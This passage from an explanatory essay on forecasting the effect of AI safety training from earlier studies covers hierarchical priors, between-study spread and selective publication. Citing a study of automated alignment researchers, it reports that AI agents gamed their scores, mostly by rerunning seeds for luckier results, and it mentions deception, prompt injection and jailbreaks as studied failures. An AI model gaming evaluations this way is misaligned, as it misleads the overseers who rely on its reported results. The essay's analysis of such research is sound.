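| DerSimonian-Laird | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| Half-normal prior, scale 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| Half-normal prior, scale 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| Half-normal prior, scale 1.0 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.54 |

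The mean hardly changes, but the standard deviation more than doubles from the first row to the last. With the scale of 0.5, the 95% interval for the new effect runs from about −0.1 to 1.8, instead of 0.1 to 1.5. For the model that deceives half the time, this interval corresponds to a deception rate between 14% and 52% after the training. The probability that the training makes deception worse rises from about 1% to about 3%.

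The scale matters quite a lot here, which is uncomfortable because the forecaster chose it. Röver and colleagues accept that analysts may reasonably disagree, and that with few studies the estimate of τ may largely reflect the prior. They add that overestimating τ is usually less harmful than underestimating it, because it leads to wider intervals and less borrowing from other studies. So it makes sense to choose the scale before seeing the results, report the results at half and double that scale, and prefer the wider prior when in doubt. The hand-calculated prior with a standard deviation of 0.36 is fine for learning the method, but a team that would deploy a model based on the forecast should use a standard deviation closer to 0.45.

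### When the normal distribution is too tidy

The model also assumes that the true effects follow a normal distribution, which makes extreme effects very rare. If one safety method is far better than the rest, the model shrinks the estimate of its effect too far toward the average, as happened with the estimate of Roberto Clemente's batting average. It also distorts the forecast for ordinary methods.

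Adding a seventh invented study to the six, with an estimate of 4.0 and a standard error of 0.3, raises the DerSimonian-Laird estimate of τ from 0.31 to 1.2 and μ from 0.79 to 1.36. One result that may never be repeated would lead the forecaster to expect a typical new method to do better than five of the six original studies.

A *t* distribution handles this better because it has heavier tails. An effect more than three scale units from the centre has a probability of 0.3% under a normal distribution, but 4% under a *t* distribution with four degrees of freedom (fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails). The seventh study can then be a rare exception, without greatly inflating the estimated spread among all methods. An even more flexible option is to leave the shape unrestricted, so that the distribution can be skewed or have two peaks. Two peaks might be expected if an intervention helps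 in some languages and backfires in others.

These models need a lot of data. Ganong and colleagues use the normal version when they have three to five earlier estimates and fit the richer versions only when they have dozens. In three of their four larger collections, the data rejected the normal distribution in favour of a richer one. This suggests that the normal distribution is often wrong and that small collections contain too little data to show it. With seven studies, no statistical method can determine whether the 4.0 is a breakthrough, a coding error or the first sign of a heavy tail, so the forecaster should closely read the paper that reported it.

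The Bayesian treatment of τ averages normal distributions with different widths, so the resulting prior has heavier tails than a single normal distribution. It therefore has less influence on the estimate than a normal prior would when a new test result strongly conflicts with it. Forecasters who want that influence to fall faster can add a vague component to the prior, making it a robust mixture.

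### The average effect is not the next effect

The most common error with these methods is to use the uncertainty about μ as the prior for one new case. This mistake is easy to make because most meta-analyses prominently report the average with a confidence interval, and many leave out the predictive interval.

In the six-study example, the mistaken prior would have a standard deviation of 0.18 instead of 0.36. Suppose the new model's test shows no effect, with a standard error of 0.20. The posterior mean is 0.19 under the correct prior but 0.44 under the mistaken one, so the forecaster would still expect a substantial effect that the test did not find. The error gets worse as the literature grows. With hundreds of earlier studies, the standard error of μ would be close to zero, and no realistic test of the new model could shift the forecast.

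Something like this seems to have happened in a dispute about charity. The Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by their effect on wellbeing, used a meta-analysis to estimate the benefits of StrongMinds, which provides group therapy for depression in Uganda and Zambia. In *Talking through depression*, McGuire, Dupret and colleagues (2023) pooled 74 randomised trials of psychotherapy in low- and middle-income countries, used the result as a prior, and updated it with evidence on StrongMinds itself. The only completed trial of StrongMinds was unpublished, but people had heard that the effect was small, so the institute used the result of a similar programme, reduced by 95%, as a placeholder.

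The placeholder for the trial had little effect on the estimate for StrongMinds. It was equivalent to 0.05 wellbeing-adjusted life years, the institute's unit of benefit, and lowered the estimate only from 1.49 to 1.26, which is still 25 times the placeholder. If the prior and the placeholder's distribution were both roughly normal, the prior must have had about 84% of the weight.

Gregory Lewis, who had reviewed a draft of the report, argued that the institute had calculated the average effect of psychotherapy programmes instead of the effect of one programme. In a basic version of the institute's own model, the average effect was 0.64 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.54 to 0.74. The interval for the effect in a new study ran from −0.27 to 1.55, about nine times as wide. As far as Lewis could tell, the institute had built its prior from the narrow interval.

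He gave a comparison with height. Suppose the average height of 100 people is 5 feet 7 inches, and you then measure someone at 5 feet. The average is a very poor reason to conclude that this person is really about 5 feet 6. In the same way, a bad result for StrongMinds should change our view of psychotherapy only slightly, but it should change our view of StrongMinds a great deal. (Height is an extreme case, as he acknowledged, because a tape measure has almost no chance error. A trial has more, so some shrinkage is right.)

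Lewis also noticed that the prior put the chance of a negative effect very close to zero, although more than one trial in the collection had a negative result. Chance error can turn a small positive effect into a negative estimate, so this check isn't conclusive. But it is quick, and a forecaster whose prior practically excludes results already in her data should find out why.

A forecaster can fit a model that correctly allows for differences between studies, estimate τ well, and still leave τ out when she constructs the prior. One reader defended the report by pointing out that its model did allow for these differences, which is true but doesn't answer the objection.

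The institute also defended the weight it gave its prior by arguing that a trial may not represent a charity's programme as it normally runs. In a recent trial of Friendship Bench, a therapy charity in Zimbabwe, attendance was around 90%, while the charity's own monitoring data suggested about 30%. The institute suspected a similar mismatch for StrongMinds. This concern is fair, and AI evaluations have the same problem when the test differs from real use. It is a reason to treat the trial as a noisier measurement by increasing its standard error, but it doesn't justify a narrow prior, because the other 74 trials are no closer to StrongMinds' normal programme.

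The critic appears to be right about the statistics. He guessed that the correct interval would have cut the estimate for StrongMinds by slightly more than half. He and the institute also disagreed about outliers and the quality of the trials, so this correction alone would not have settled the argument.

The Happier Lives Institute's *HLI Public Response to Unjournal Evaluation* (2025) concerns a later version of the analysis, from November 2024. By then the StrongMinds trial was available, and its effect was indeed small and not statistically significant. The institute adjusted the weights of its data sources by judgement, which it describes as its only purely subjective adjustment, and showed how other weights would change the result. It argues that an organisation that has to recommend a charity can't avoid such choices. That seems right, and an openly chosen weight is at least easier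 to argue about than one that a formula produces by mistake. Still, a predictive prior would have given the institute a principled starting weight.

### When there is only one earlier study

A safety team often has just one earlier result. Röver and Friede (2025), in *Meta-analytic-predictive priors based on a single study*, show that the hierarchical model still works in this case, although all the information about τ has to come from outside. With a flat prior on μ and a known τ, the prior for the new effect is centred on the old estimate and has a variance of:

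*s*² + 2τ²

The term τ² appears twice because the true effects in the old study and the new case each deviate from μ by a separate random amount. When τ is uncertain, the forecaster replaces τ² with its average under the prior for τ, which is 0.25 for a half-normal prior with scale 0.5.

For the team with 50 and 27 deceptive answers, the estimate was 0.99 and the standard error 0.30. The prior for the next model has a variance of 0.09 + 2 × 0.25, or 0.59, which gives a standard deviation of 0.77 and a 95% interval from about −0.6 to 2.6. If the next model deceives half the time, the method might lower that rate to 7% or raise it to 65%. The team's interval for the model it tested was 17% to 40%, so most of the uncertainty about the next model comes from τ.

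Röver and Friede illustrate the method with Alport syndrome, a rare kidney disease. A randomised trial of the drug ramipril had recruited only 20 children, too few to give a useful estimate on their own. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which the disease progressed with and without the drug, was 0.51, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 2.20. An observational study of 70 patients had found a hazard ratio of 0.53. With a half-normal prior on τ, including those 70 patients improved the estimate about as much as adding 26 patients to the trial would have, which would have more than doubled its size. The combined interval ran from 0.19 to 1.39, which still includes 1, so it didn't show whether the drug works.

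They also varied the prior on τ, since the data could not correct it. With a scale of 0.5, the 95% interval for the new effect was the old estimate plus or minus 1.72 on the log scale. Halving the scale reduced this to 1.13, and doubling it gave 3.18. The choice of distribution made less difference, except for two with very heavy tails. With the same median, a half-Cauchy prior gave plus or minus 4.85, a factor of about 128 in either direction, and one form of the Lomax distribution gave 7.05. Such priors do little harm when many studies constrain their tails, but they are a bad choice when there is only one study.

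A better source for τ is a large set of meta-analyses from another field. Van Zwet and colleagues used 1,635 meta-analyses from the Cochrane database of systematic reviews, covering 18,368 medical trials. Each contained at least five trials, since smaller ones provide little information about τ. They put all the effects on a common scale, in units of roughly one standard deviation of the outcome. The median size of the average effect was 0.28 and the median τ was 0.16, so differences between trials of the same treatment are typically about half as large as the effect. In a quarter of the meta-analyses, τ was above 0.30. A τ of 0.16 on this scale is roughly 0.3 on the log odds scale, close to the value in the six-study example.

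In one example, a trial has an estimate of 0.7 and a standard error of 0.7, so the ordinary 95% interval runs from −0.7 to 2.1. If the analyst borrows only the information about τ, the interval for the average effect is slightly wider, from −0.9 to 2.2. If she also borrows the distribution of average effects, centred on zero, the estimate of the trial's own effect falls to 0.24 and the estimate of the average effect to 0.17, with a 67% probability that the average effect is positive. When a study is this noisy, borrowing the distribution of average effects makes more difference than borrowing the information about τ.

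The method was tested on a simulated database with the same properties as the real one. When analysts ignored differences between trials, their 95% intervals contained the true average effect only 82% of the time, and only 63% of the time if they looked just at statistically significant trials. With the borrowed priors, the figures were 93% and 94%. The simulation favors the method, because the simulated effects came from the same distributions that supplied the priors. A partial check on the real trials avoids this problem, but it measures the average error, not how often the intervals contain the true effect. These intervals are for the average effect, and a forecast for one new setting needs a wider interval.

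The reanalysis of METR's productivity trial applied the same approach to AI. It borrowed τ from 276 meta-analyses in medicine and just six in economics. The typical τ, measured on the logarithm of the time a task takes, was 0.22 in medicine and 0.31 in economics. With the economics priors, the estimated slowdown in METR's trial was between 2% and 38%. But the 95% interval for the effect in a new trial of the same kind ran from developers working 2.4 times faster to developers taking 2.8 times as long. The medical priors gave a somewhat narrower range.

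These results are for the AI tools of early 2025, and the intervals don't account for improvements since then. Even for those tools, the reanalyst thought the intervals were probably too narrow, because the effect of AI may vary more between settings than the effect of a drug does. The same may be true of safety interventions, so a forecaster who borrows τ from medicine should probably treat it as a low estimate and repeat the calculation with a value about twice as large.

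### A real example: warnings about AI persuasion

Few research teams have pooled several tests of a safety intervention. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, September 2026) does so for a short warning telling people that a language model can be instructed to persuade them and may present information selectively. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

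In two experiments, 3,208 Americans gave their opinion on a political topic, talked to a model that was trying to change it, and then gave their opinion again. A random subset saw the warning first. The first experiment used GPT-4.1 and covered housing policy, and the model argued either from facts or from emotion. The second used Grok 4.5, covered 15 topics, and added a more specific warning that told people which side the model would argue for.

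The warning reduced the change in opinion by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale in the first experiment. In the second, the general warning reduced it by 3.2 points and the specific one by 3.5, although the result for the general warning just missed statistical significance. Opinions moved by very different amounts on different topics, so Orchinik and Rand converted each effect into a percentage of the change among people who saw no warning. They pooled the resulting 32 estimates, two from the first experiment and 30 from the second, with a multilevel model that allowed for the shared control groups. On average, the warnings reduced persuasion by 48%, with a 95% interval from 37% to 60%. The warnings had no significant effect on people's general trust in AI.

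The pooled effect looks more precise as a percentage than in points. The pooled percentage is 8.3 times its standard error. Pooling the same effects in points gives an average reduction of 2.1 points, which is only 3.0 times its standard error. Both analyses support the warning, but a forecaster who reads only the percentage would be more confident than one who reads only the points.

The 32 estimates showed no sign of real differences. *Q* was 17.7, well below the 31 that chance alone would produce on average, so a DerSimonian-Laird calculation would put τ at zero. The predictive prior for a similar warning on another chatbot would then have the same interval as the average, 37% to 60%.

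The interval may be about right for a new political topic with the same wording and a similar model. But each combination of topic and warning in the second experiment had fewer than 30 people on average, so the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences between topics. The interval is much too narrow for another team's warning on another chatbot. The 32 estimates come from two experiments by one team, with the same general warning in both, so for this purpose they amount to two studies, or arguably one, and can't show how much the effect depends on the wording, the model or the way people use it.

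She would have to take τ from another source, as with a single study. If she thought true reductions vary between such settings with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points (an invented figure), her prior would have a standard deviation of √(5.8² + 15²), or about 16 points, and a 95% interval from 17% to 80%. She could still be fairly confident that a warning of this kind helps, but not that it halves the effect of AI persuasion.

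## How selective publication distorts the prior, and by how much

All six invented studies of honesty training found a statistically significant effect, with Z between 2.0 and 3.6. If the true effects had an average of 0.79 and a standard deviation of 0.31, as the DerSimonian-Laird calculation suggested, about four in six tests of these sizes should reach significance, and the chance that all six would is about 5%. Perhaps the six teams were lucky, but it seems more likely that other teams ran similar tests, found nothing clear and did not publish.

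*Selective publication* means that a result's chance of being reported depends on the result itself. Authors, reviewers and laboratories can all select results this way without being dishonest.

### What a significance filter does to the average

Suppose a method has the same true effect, 0.30, in every study, and each study has a standard error of 0.25. An estimate shows a significant benefit if it is above 1.96 × 0.25, or 0.49. (Estimates below −0.49 are significant too, but they are rare enough here to ignore.) Every estimate that shows a significant benefit is therefore at least 1.6 times the true effect, even if the study was done carefully.

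The average of the significant benefits follows from a standard formula for a normal distribution with its lower part cut off:

average above the cutoff = true effect + standard error × (height of the standard normal curve at the cutoff ÷ area above the cutoff)

1. The cutoff is (0.49 − 0.30) ÷ 0.25, or 0.76 standard errors above the true effect.
2. At that point the curve has a height of 0.299, and 22.4% of its area lies above.
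3. The ratio of the two is 1.34. Multiplied by 0.25, it gives 0.33.
4. The average is 0.30 + 0.33, or 0.63.

A reader who saw only the significant results would expect the method to lower a deception rate from 50% to 35%, but the method lowers it only to 43%.

In practice, some insignificant results are published. Suppose they are a tenth as likely to be published as significant ones. Out of 1,000 studies, about 224 are significant and all of these are published, along with about 78 of the other 776. The 224 average 0.63 and the 78 average 0.20, so the published average is 0.52. This is closer to the 0.30 average of all 1,000 studies than 0.63 is, but still far above it.

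The next table repeats the calculation for other standard errors. The true effect is 0.30 in every row.

| Standard error | Smallest significant benefit | Share of studies that find one | Their average | Published average if other results appear a tenth as often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 85% | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 0.15 | 0.29 | 52% | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 | 22% | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| 0.40 | 0.78 | 11% | 0.98 | 0.64 |

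Selective publication distorts noisier studies more, because the cutoff for significance rises with the standard error while the true effect stays the same. With a standard error of 0.10, the true effect is above the cutoff, so the filter removes only the 15% of studies with the lowest estimates. With a standard error of 0.40, a study can reach significance only by overestimating the effect by a factor of at least 2.6. Many safety tests are noisier still. The ten-prompt test of fine-tuning defences by Akram and colleagues had a standard error of about 1.0, so its estimated log odds ratio had to be almost 2 to reach significance. An effect of that size would cut a 50% rate of unsafe answers to 12%.

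Collecting more studies doesn't remove the bias if they were all selected the same way. If the true effect is 0.30, twenty significant studies with standard errors of 0.25 would average about 0.63, with a standard error of 0.06. The 95% interval would run from 0.52 to 0.74, well above the true effect.

### What the filter does to τ

Selection also changes how much the published estimates differ from one another, and it can make τ look either too small or too large.

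Suppose first that the true effects vary, with an average of 0.30 and a τ of 0.20. Every study has a standard error of 0.25, and only significant benefits are published. Before selection, the estimates have a standard deviation of √(0.20² + 0.25²), or 0.32. After selection, they all lie above 0.49, with an average of 0.69 and a standard deviation of 0.16. That is less than the 0.25 expected from chance error alone, so the forecaster will estimate τ as zero. With 20 such studies, her predictive prior would have a mean of 0.69 and a standard deviation of 0.06. For a new model, a typical effect of 0.30 would lie nearly seven standard deviations below her mean.

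When the studies differ in size, selective publication instead inflates τ. Suppose the true effect is 0.30 everywhere, and the literature consists of five studies with standard errors of 0.10 and five with standard errors of 0.40. If only significant benefits are published, the large studies average 0.33 and the small ones 0.98. *Q* then averages about 16, compared with the 9 expected without selection. That corresponds to a τ of about 0.13, although the true τ is zero. As in the six-study example, the larger τ gives the small studies more weight, which raises the pooled average from 0.37 to 0.41.

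A forecaster therefore can't assume that a wide predictive prior will make up for selective publication, because in the first case the filter removes the differences that would have widened the prior.

### Selection without significance tests

Many machine-learning papers report no significance test, so selection usually depends on the size of the improvement instead.

The simplest distortion is that failures stay unpublished. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) collects evidence of this from several fields. It cites Franco and colleagues, who found that researchers never wrote up roughly two thirds of the null results from a set of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation, so most of the loss happened before peer review.

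*Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha, 2024) describes selection in machine learning as a threshold, where a team publishes its classifier if the measured accuracy is high enough. Such a threshold inflates the published accuracy of small tests more than that of large ones. Suppose, for example, that every classifier in a field is right 75% of the time and that teams publish only when they measure more than 75%. The average published accuracy will be about 80% for tests on 50 people and about 76% for tests on 1,000 people.

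Saidi and colleagues show the same pattern in real classifiers that detect Alzheimer's disease or schizophrenia from brain scans. Reported accuracy falls as samples grow, although more data should make a classifier better. They attribute this to reused test sets as well as unpublished failures. A team that adjusts its model after every look at the test results fits the model to the quirks of that test set, which also inflates reported accuracy most in small studies.

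Researchers can also choose the benchmark, and this choice can greatly change the measured effect. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents built to correct an *alignment failure*, a kind of unwanted behaviour such as deception. The agents propose a training method, train a small model with it, look at the score and try again. In one run, they worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing. They received scores from only one benchmark, and their best method closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score on it. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2% of the gap and widened it by 12%.

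Chen and colleagues repeated this with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Three teams of agents each worked with a different benchmark, and each team improved on its own benchmark. On the benchmarks that a team had not seen, the average change was close to zero. If someone published only the favourable benchmark from such a run, the result would be true but nearly useless for a forecast.

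Researchers can also select results by choosing among *seeds*, the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run. Chen and colleagues monitored their agents for cheating and confirmed it for 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of the 39, the agents had rerun the same model in the hope of a better score. One agent described this in its written reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". If the effect varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3, as in the previous example of training noise, a team that reports the best of five runs will overstate the effect by 0.35 on average.

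Weak comparison methods are a different problem because they don't involve chance. Lee cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. In 76 of the articles (93%), the researchers claimed to beat the standard numerical methods, but about 60 of those claims (79%) relied on weak baselines, such as a slow or outdated version of the standard method. McGreivy and Hakim concluded that negative results were missing mainly because researchers almost never publish them.

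A safety paper can overstate the benefit of a new training method by comparing it with an untouched model when a simpler alternative exists. Suppose the untouched model gives unsafe answers 30% of the time, a one-line instruction lowers this to 18%, and the new training lowers it to 15% (invented figures). The training has a log odds ratio of 0.89 against the untouched model but only 0.22 against the instruction. A larger test would estimate the 0.89 more precisely but would not move it toward 0.22.

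### The best of many variants

When a team reports the best of many variants, the size of the winner's curse depends on how many it tried. Suppose a team tests 150 equally good methods once each. On average, only one result in 150 will be more than 2.5 standard errors above the methods' shared true effect, so the highest result will typically be near that point. Its average is slightly higher, about 2.6 standard errors above the true effect. The average excess is 0.85 standard errors for the best of three and 1.5 for the best of ten.

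With a standard error of 0.25, the best of 150 methods with no real effect would therefore appear to have an effect of about 0.66, enough to lower a 50% deception rate to 34%. That result would be statistically significant by the usual test.

Real methods aren't all equally good, which makes the error smaller. If the true effects also have a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard deviation of the estimates is √(0.25² + 0.25²), or 0.35, and the best estimate will be about 0.92 above the average. Half of the variance in the estimates is real, so about half of that 0.92 is real too. Choosing the winning method was still sensible, because it is better than average by about 0.46, but its estimate is too high by the same amount.

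Chen and colleagues point out that their headline scores have this bias, since each is the best of roughly 150. A rough calculation suggests that luck explains only a small part of them. With around 200 test examples per benchmark and a model that starts at 50%, the share of the gap that a method closes has a standard error of about 7 points on one benchmark, or 4 points for a plain average of three. The best of 150 useless methods would then score about 11%, whereas the best method against deception scored 82%. Their scoring rule is harsher than a plain average, so luck is an even less likely explanation.

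Chance may still explain much of the ranking near the top. Chen and colleagues ran separate audits in which one AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation and then rates the worst of it from 1 to 10. On deception, the untrained model was rated 7.5, a method from the middle of the ranking 5.4 and the winning method 5.7. On prompt injection, the ratings were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. So the method from the middle of the ranking improved the audit ratings about as much as the winning method did. Chen and colleagues offer other explanations, for example that the benchmarks can produce only limited general improvement, and with four audited methods per failure they can't tell which is right. But a forecaster who has only the winning benchmark score should expect a less impressive result from an independent test.

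### Published results compared with complete records

These calculations show how large the distortion could be under assumed publication rates. Measuring the actual distortion requires an *unselected sample*, a set of studies whose results are all known, regardless of outcome.

One of the best comparisons concerns *nudges*, small changes in how a choice is presented, such as a reminder or a simpler letter. DellaVigna and Linos (2020), in *RCTs to Scale*, compared 26 randomised trials from academic journals, covering 74 nudges, with 126 trials by two units that design nudges for federal and local government in the United States. The units had kept records of every trial they ran from 2015 to July 2019, and 87% of those trials had not been written up as papers.

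Nudges reported in journals raised take-up of things such as vaccines or savings plans by 8.7 percentage points on average, while those run by government nudge units raised it by 1.4 points. A forecaster who had read every journal article and averaged the results correctly would have overestimated the effect of a typical government nudge sixfold.

The journal trials were also much noisier, with a median of 484 participants per nudge, compared with 10,006 in the units' trials. In the journals, more than four times as many trials had a most significant result just above the threshold for significance (Z from 1.96 to 2.96) as just below it (0.96 to 1.96). The units' trials had no such jump. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that trials without a significant result had a one-in-ten chance of publication, the same figure as in the calculation above, but the standard error was as large as the estimate.

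The share of the gap that comes from selection is less certain. When DellaVigna and Linos adjusted statistically for selection, the journal average fell from 8.6 points to 3.2, which closes three quarters of the gap. But the standard error of the 3.2 was 1.9, so selection could explain much less of the gap, or all of it. They also found that the journal nudges with large samples had effects of around 1 point, much like the units' nudges. From this they concluded that selective publication, made worse by noisy trials, can account for the full difference.

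Stronger nudges, rather than selective publication, could explain why the journal trials found larger effects. Researchers in those trials met people in person more often, while the units mostly sent letters and emails. Such differences explain two thirds of the gap when sample sizes are left out of the analysis. The two explanations overlap because in-person trials also tend to be small, and the data can't cleanly separate them. Under either explanation, 8.7 is a bad prior mean for forecasting the effect of the next government nudge.

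Researchers later wrote up 16 of the units' own 126 trials as academic papers, and significant results were over-represented among the 16. This selection biased the average much less than in the journals because the trials were large, which kept noise low, and their effects varied little.

DellaVigna and Linos also asked people to predict the units' results. The median forecast was 4 points, nearly three times the true average, but the median among people who worked on nudges in practice was 1.95 points. This is probably because the practitioners had seen the unsuccessful trials, while the other forecasters had mostly read the published ones. Safety researchers inside an AI company may have a similar advantage over outsiders who read only the papers.

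A *registered report* is an article that a journal agrees to publish before anyone knows the results, so the results can't affect whether it is published. In psychology, Scheel and colleagues found positive results in 96% of 152 ordinary papers and 44% of 71 registered reports, according to Lee.

If the two kinds of paper tested similar hypotheses in similar ways, the drop from 96% to 44% positive results implies that a negative result had only about one thirtieth of a positive result's chance of being published. At that rate, the published average in the example with a true effect of 0.30 and a standard error of 0.25 would be 0.59. But researchers may choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses, and in ordinary papers they can turn a negative result into a positive one by trying other analyses. Either could explain part of the drop. The percentages also don't measure effect sizes, so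 they can't be used directly to correct a prior.

### Thirty ideas from AI safety researchers

Nobody in AI safety seems to have made a comparison like the one for nudges. The closest is probably the set of human ideas that Chen and colleagues collected as a baseline for their automated researchers. They asked 28 people for a total of 30 training methods and tested all 30, so the results didn't affect which ideas entered the sample.

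All 28 experts had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten alignment failures in the study. They chose the failure they felt most confident about. They had up to eight hours per idea to specify the training objective, the data sources and how to generate the data. They could use AI assistants to search for papers and to help with writing, but the concept had to be their own. A second expert reviewed each submission and could ask for corrections or reject it. Chen and colleagues then implemented the accepted ideas and trained a small open model with each, using three seeds.

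They tested each idea on three to five benchmarks per failure and measured what share of the gap to a perfect result it closed on each. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. The score is zero if even one benchmark result doesn't improve, or if the idea fails a capability check by causing a clear loss in general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following.

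The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The following figures come from the paper's first version, which was more confidently titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026).

| Alignment failure | Human ideas | Scores marked for human ideas | Best automated method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 6 | 51% and 68% | 82% |
| Jailbreaks | 7 | 10% | 67% |
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's stated belief) | 4 | 12% | 26% |
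| Prompt injection | 3 | 2% and 15% | 79% |
| Power seeking | 1 | 23%, but failed the capability check | 41% |
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 5 | None above zero | 96% |
| Social bias | 4 | None above zero | 60% |

The scores marked for deception and prompt injection may also include ideas that failed the capability check. No idea that passed the check scored above zero on three of the seven failures (power seeking, reward hacking and social bias), which account for 10 of the 30 ideas.

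People did best on deception. Anthropic, the AI company that published the study, reports that the six ideas averaged 20% of the gap. If that average includes the two marked scores, 51% and 68%, they account for 119 of the 120 percentage points in the total, and the other four ideas together achieved almost nothing. If only the 68% idea had been published, readers would have seen an effect more than three times the average of the ideas people tried.

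We can't simply use these scores as the mean of a prior, partly because the scoring rule is strict. In another experiment, an automated method closed 37% of the gap on one sycophancy benchmark but only about 1% on a second, and its overall score was 4.5%. Noise can also produce a zero. If an idea's true improvement on each of three benchmarks is as large as the standard error, at least one benchmark will show no improvement in about 40% of tests. So a zero in this study means the idea did not reliably help on every benchmark, though it may still have helped on most.

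The models were small as well, with between 2 and 7 billion parameters, and each method had only about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. A method that fails under these conditions could work on a larger model with more training. (The best automated methods did keep working on models up to 4.7 times larger, but nobody tested the unsuccessful human ideas there.)

The most serious limitation is that each idea was a single attempt. Researchers normally look at the first results, correct what went wrong and try again. The 28 people could not do this, but the automated agents could, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the best human idea. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the contest as a direct comparison. For the same reason, the gap between these scores and those in published papers would reflect both selective publication and the legitimate work of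 improving a method before publishing it.

Other features of the study should have made the ideas look better than average. The researchers chose the failures they felt most confident about, a second expert checked the proposals, and the target models had plenty of room to improve. Even so, at least a third of the ideas scored zero. A forecaster predicting how a plausible, untested training method will do on its first trial should probably put substantial weight on little or no reliable improvement. That would be too pessimistic for a method that its developers have already refined over many attempts. To use the 30 ideas in a hierarchical model, the forecaster would need the counts for each idea on each benchmark.

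## Correcting the prior for selective publication

The six invented studies of honesty training gave an average effect of 0.79, but all six were statistically significant, so the true average is probably lower. There are several methods for estimating how much lower, but each requires an assumption about unpublished results, and they can give very different answers on the same data.

### Regression on the standard error

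Selection for significance inflates noisy studies most, so published estimates tend to rise with their standard errors. In 1997 the epidemiologist Matthias Egger and his colleagues based a test on this. The analyst fits a line through the studies, giving the precise ones more weight:

estimate = intercept + slope × standard error

A slope well above zero is a sign of selection. Many analysts also treat the intercept as the corrected average, because it is the effect the line predicts for a study with no chance error.

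For the six studies, the slope is 3.3 and the intercept is −0.11. Taken literally, the intercept would mean that honesty training makes models slightly more deceptive, although all six teams found the opposite. The intercept is close to zero because every estimate is between 2.0 and 3.6 times its standard error.

Replacing the standard error with its square gives an intercept of 0.31. This version is PEESE (precision-effect estimate with standard errors), and the version with the unsquared standard error is PET (precision-effect test). The usual combination, PET-PEESE, uses the PEESE intercept only if the PET intercept is clearly above zero. Here it is not, so the PET-PEESE estimate is the PET intercept, −0.11.

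We can't determine from six studies whether −0.11 or 0.79 is closer to the truth. The most precise study, Study E, has a standard error of 0.15, so the intercept extrapolates beyond the data, and it depends heavily on that study. Without Study E, the intercept is 0.15, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 0.9. With all six studies and a τ of 0.31, the interval runs from −0.9 to 0.8. Even if we could estimate the slope precisely, we wouldn't know what caused it. The small studies may have tested more intensive training, in which case their larger effects are real and 0.79 is a fair average.

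The straight line is also only an approximation. In the earlier example with a true effect of 0.30, the significant results averaged 0.33, 0.42, 0.63 and 0.98 at standard errors of 0.10, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.40. These averages level off near 0.30 as the standard error falls, because very precise studies nearly always reach significance. A straight line fitted to these averages misses that bend, so its intercept is about 0.1 rather than 0.30.

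Ganong and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the true effects average zero with a standard deviation of 1 and only significant benefits get published. The intercept could then be anything from 0 to 0.8, depending on the standard errors of the published studies. They therefore accept Egger's regression as a test for selection but reject its intercept as a correction.

### Averaging only the well-powered studies

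If selection mostly affects noisy studies, the analyst can drop those and average the rest. A study has 80% power when the true effect is 2.8 times its standard error. The standard procedure is to use the regression intercept as a provisional estimate of the true effect, divide it by 2.8, and keep the studies whose standard errors are smaller than the result.

For the six studies, this limit is 0.11 ÷ 2.8, or 0.04, and no study meets it. Starting from the uncorrected 0.79 would raise the limit to 0.28, and studies C, D and E would qualify, with an average of 0.50. Starting from 0.61, the average with τ at zero, would leave only D and E, with an average of 0.41. The answer therefore depends on the provisional effect, which is what the analyst is trying to estimate.

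Larger collections can have the same problem. Ganong and colleagues reanalysed four economic literatures, and the procedure kept 45 of 71 estimates in one but only 2 of 75 in another. When many true effects are close to zero, hardly any study is precise enough to detect them. The method also fails if people publish only results in one direction, because even a perfectly precise study that found harm would be missing.

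### Selection models

A selection model estimates the true effects and the publication rates together. Larry Hedges developed early versions in the 1980s and 1990s. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) sets out a version that economists now often use, with one method for collections of studies and another for replications.

The simplest selection model has a single step at Z = 1.96. Significant benefits have a publication rate of 1, and all other results have a rate of γ. Only the ratio of the two rates matters, so a γ of 0.1 means that other results are a tenth as likely to be published. For a published study with standard error *s*:

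likelihood = normal density of the estimate × publication rate at its Z ÷ average publication rate for studies with that *s*

average publication rate = 1 − (1 − γ) × Φ((1.96*s* − μ) ÷ √(*s*² + τ²))

The normal density has mean μ and variance *s*² + τ², as in the ordinary hierarchical model. Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*, so the Φ term is the chance that a study of this size does not reach significance. With μ = 0.30, τ = 0, *s* = 0.25 and γ = 0.1, the average publication rate is 0.302, which matches the 302 published studies out of 1,000 in the earlier example. The analyst multiplies the likelihoods of all the studies and finds the μ, τ and γ that maximize the product.

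We can estimate γ without seeing the unpublished studies by comparing published studies of different precision. Suppose again that the true effect is 0.30 and γ is 0.1. Among published studies with a standard error of 0.10, 98% will be significant, and among those with a standard error of 0.40, 56% will be. Without selection, 56% of the noisier studies would be significant only if the true effect were about 0.84. The precise studies average 0.32, which rules that out, so many insignificant noisy studies must be missing.

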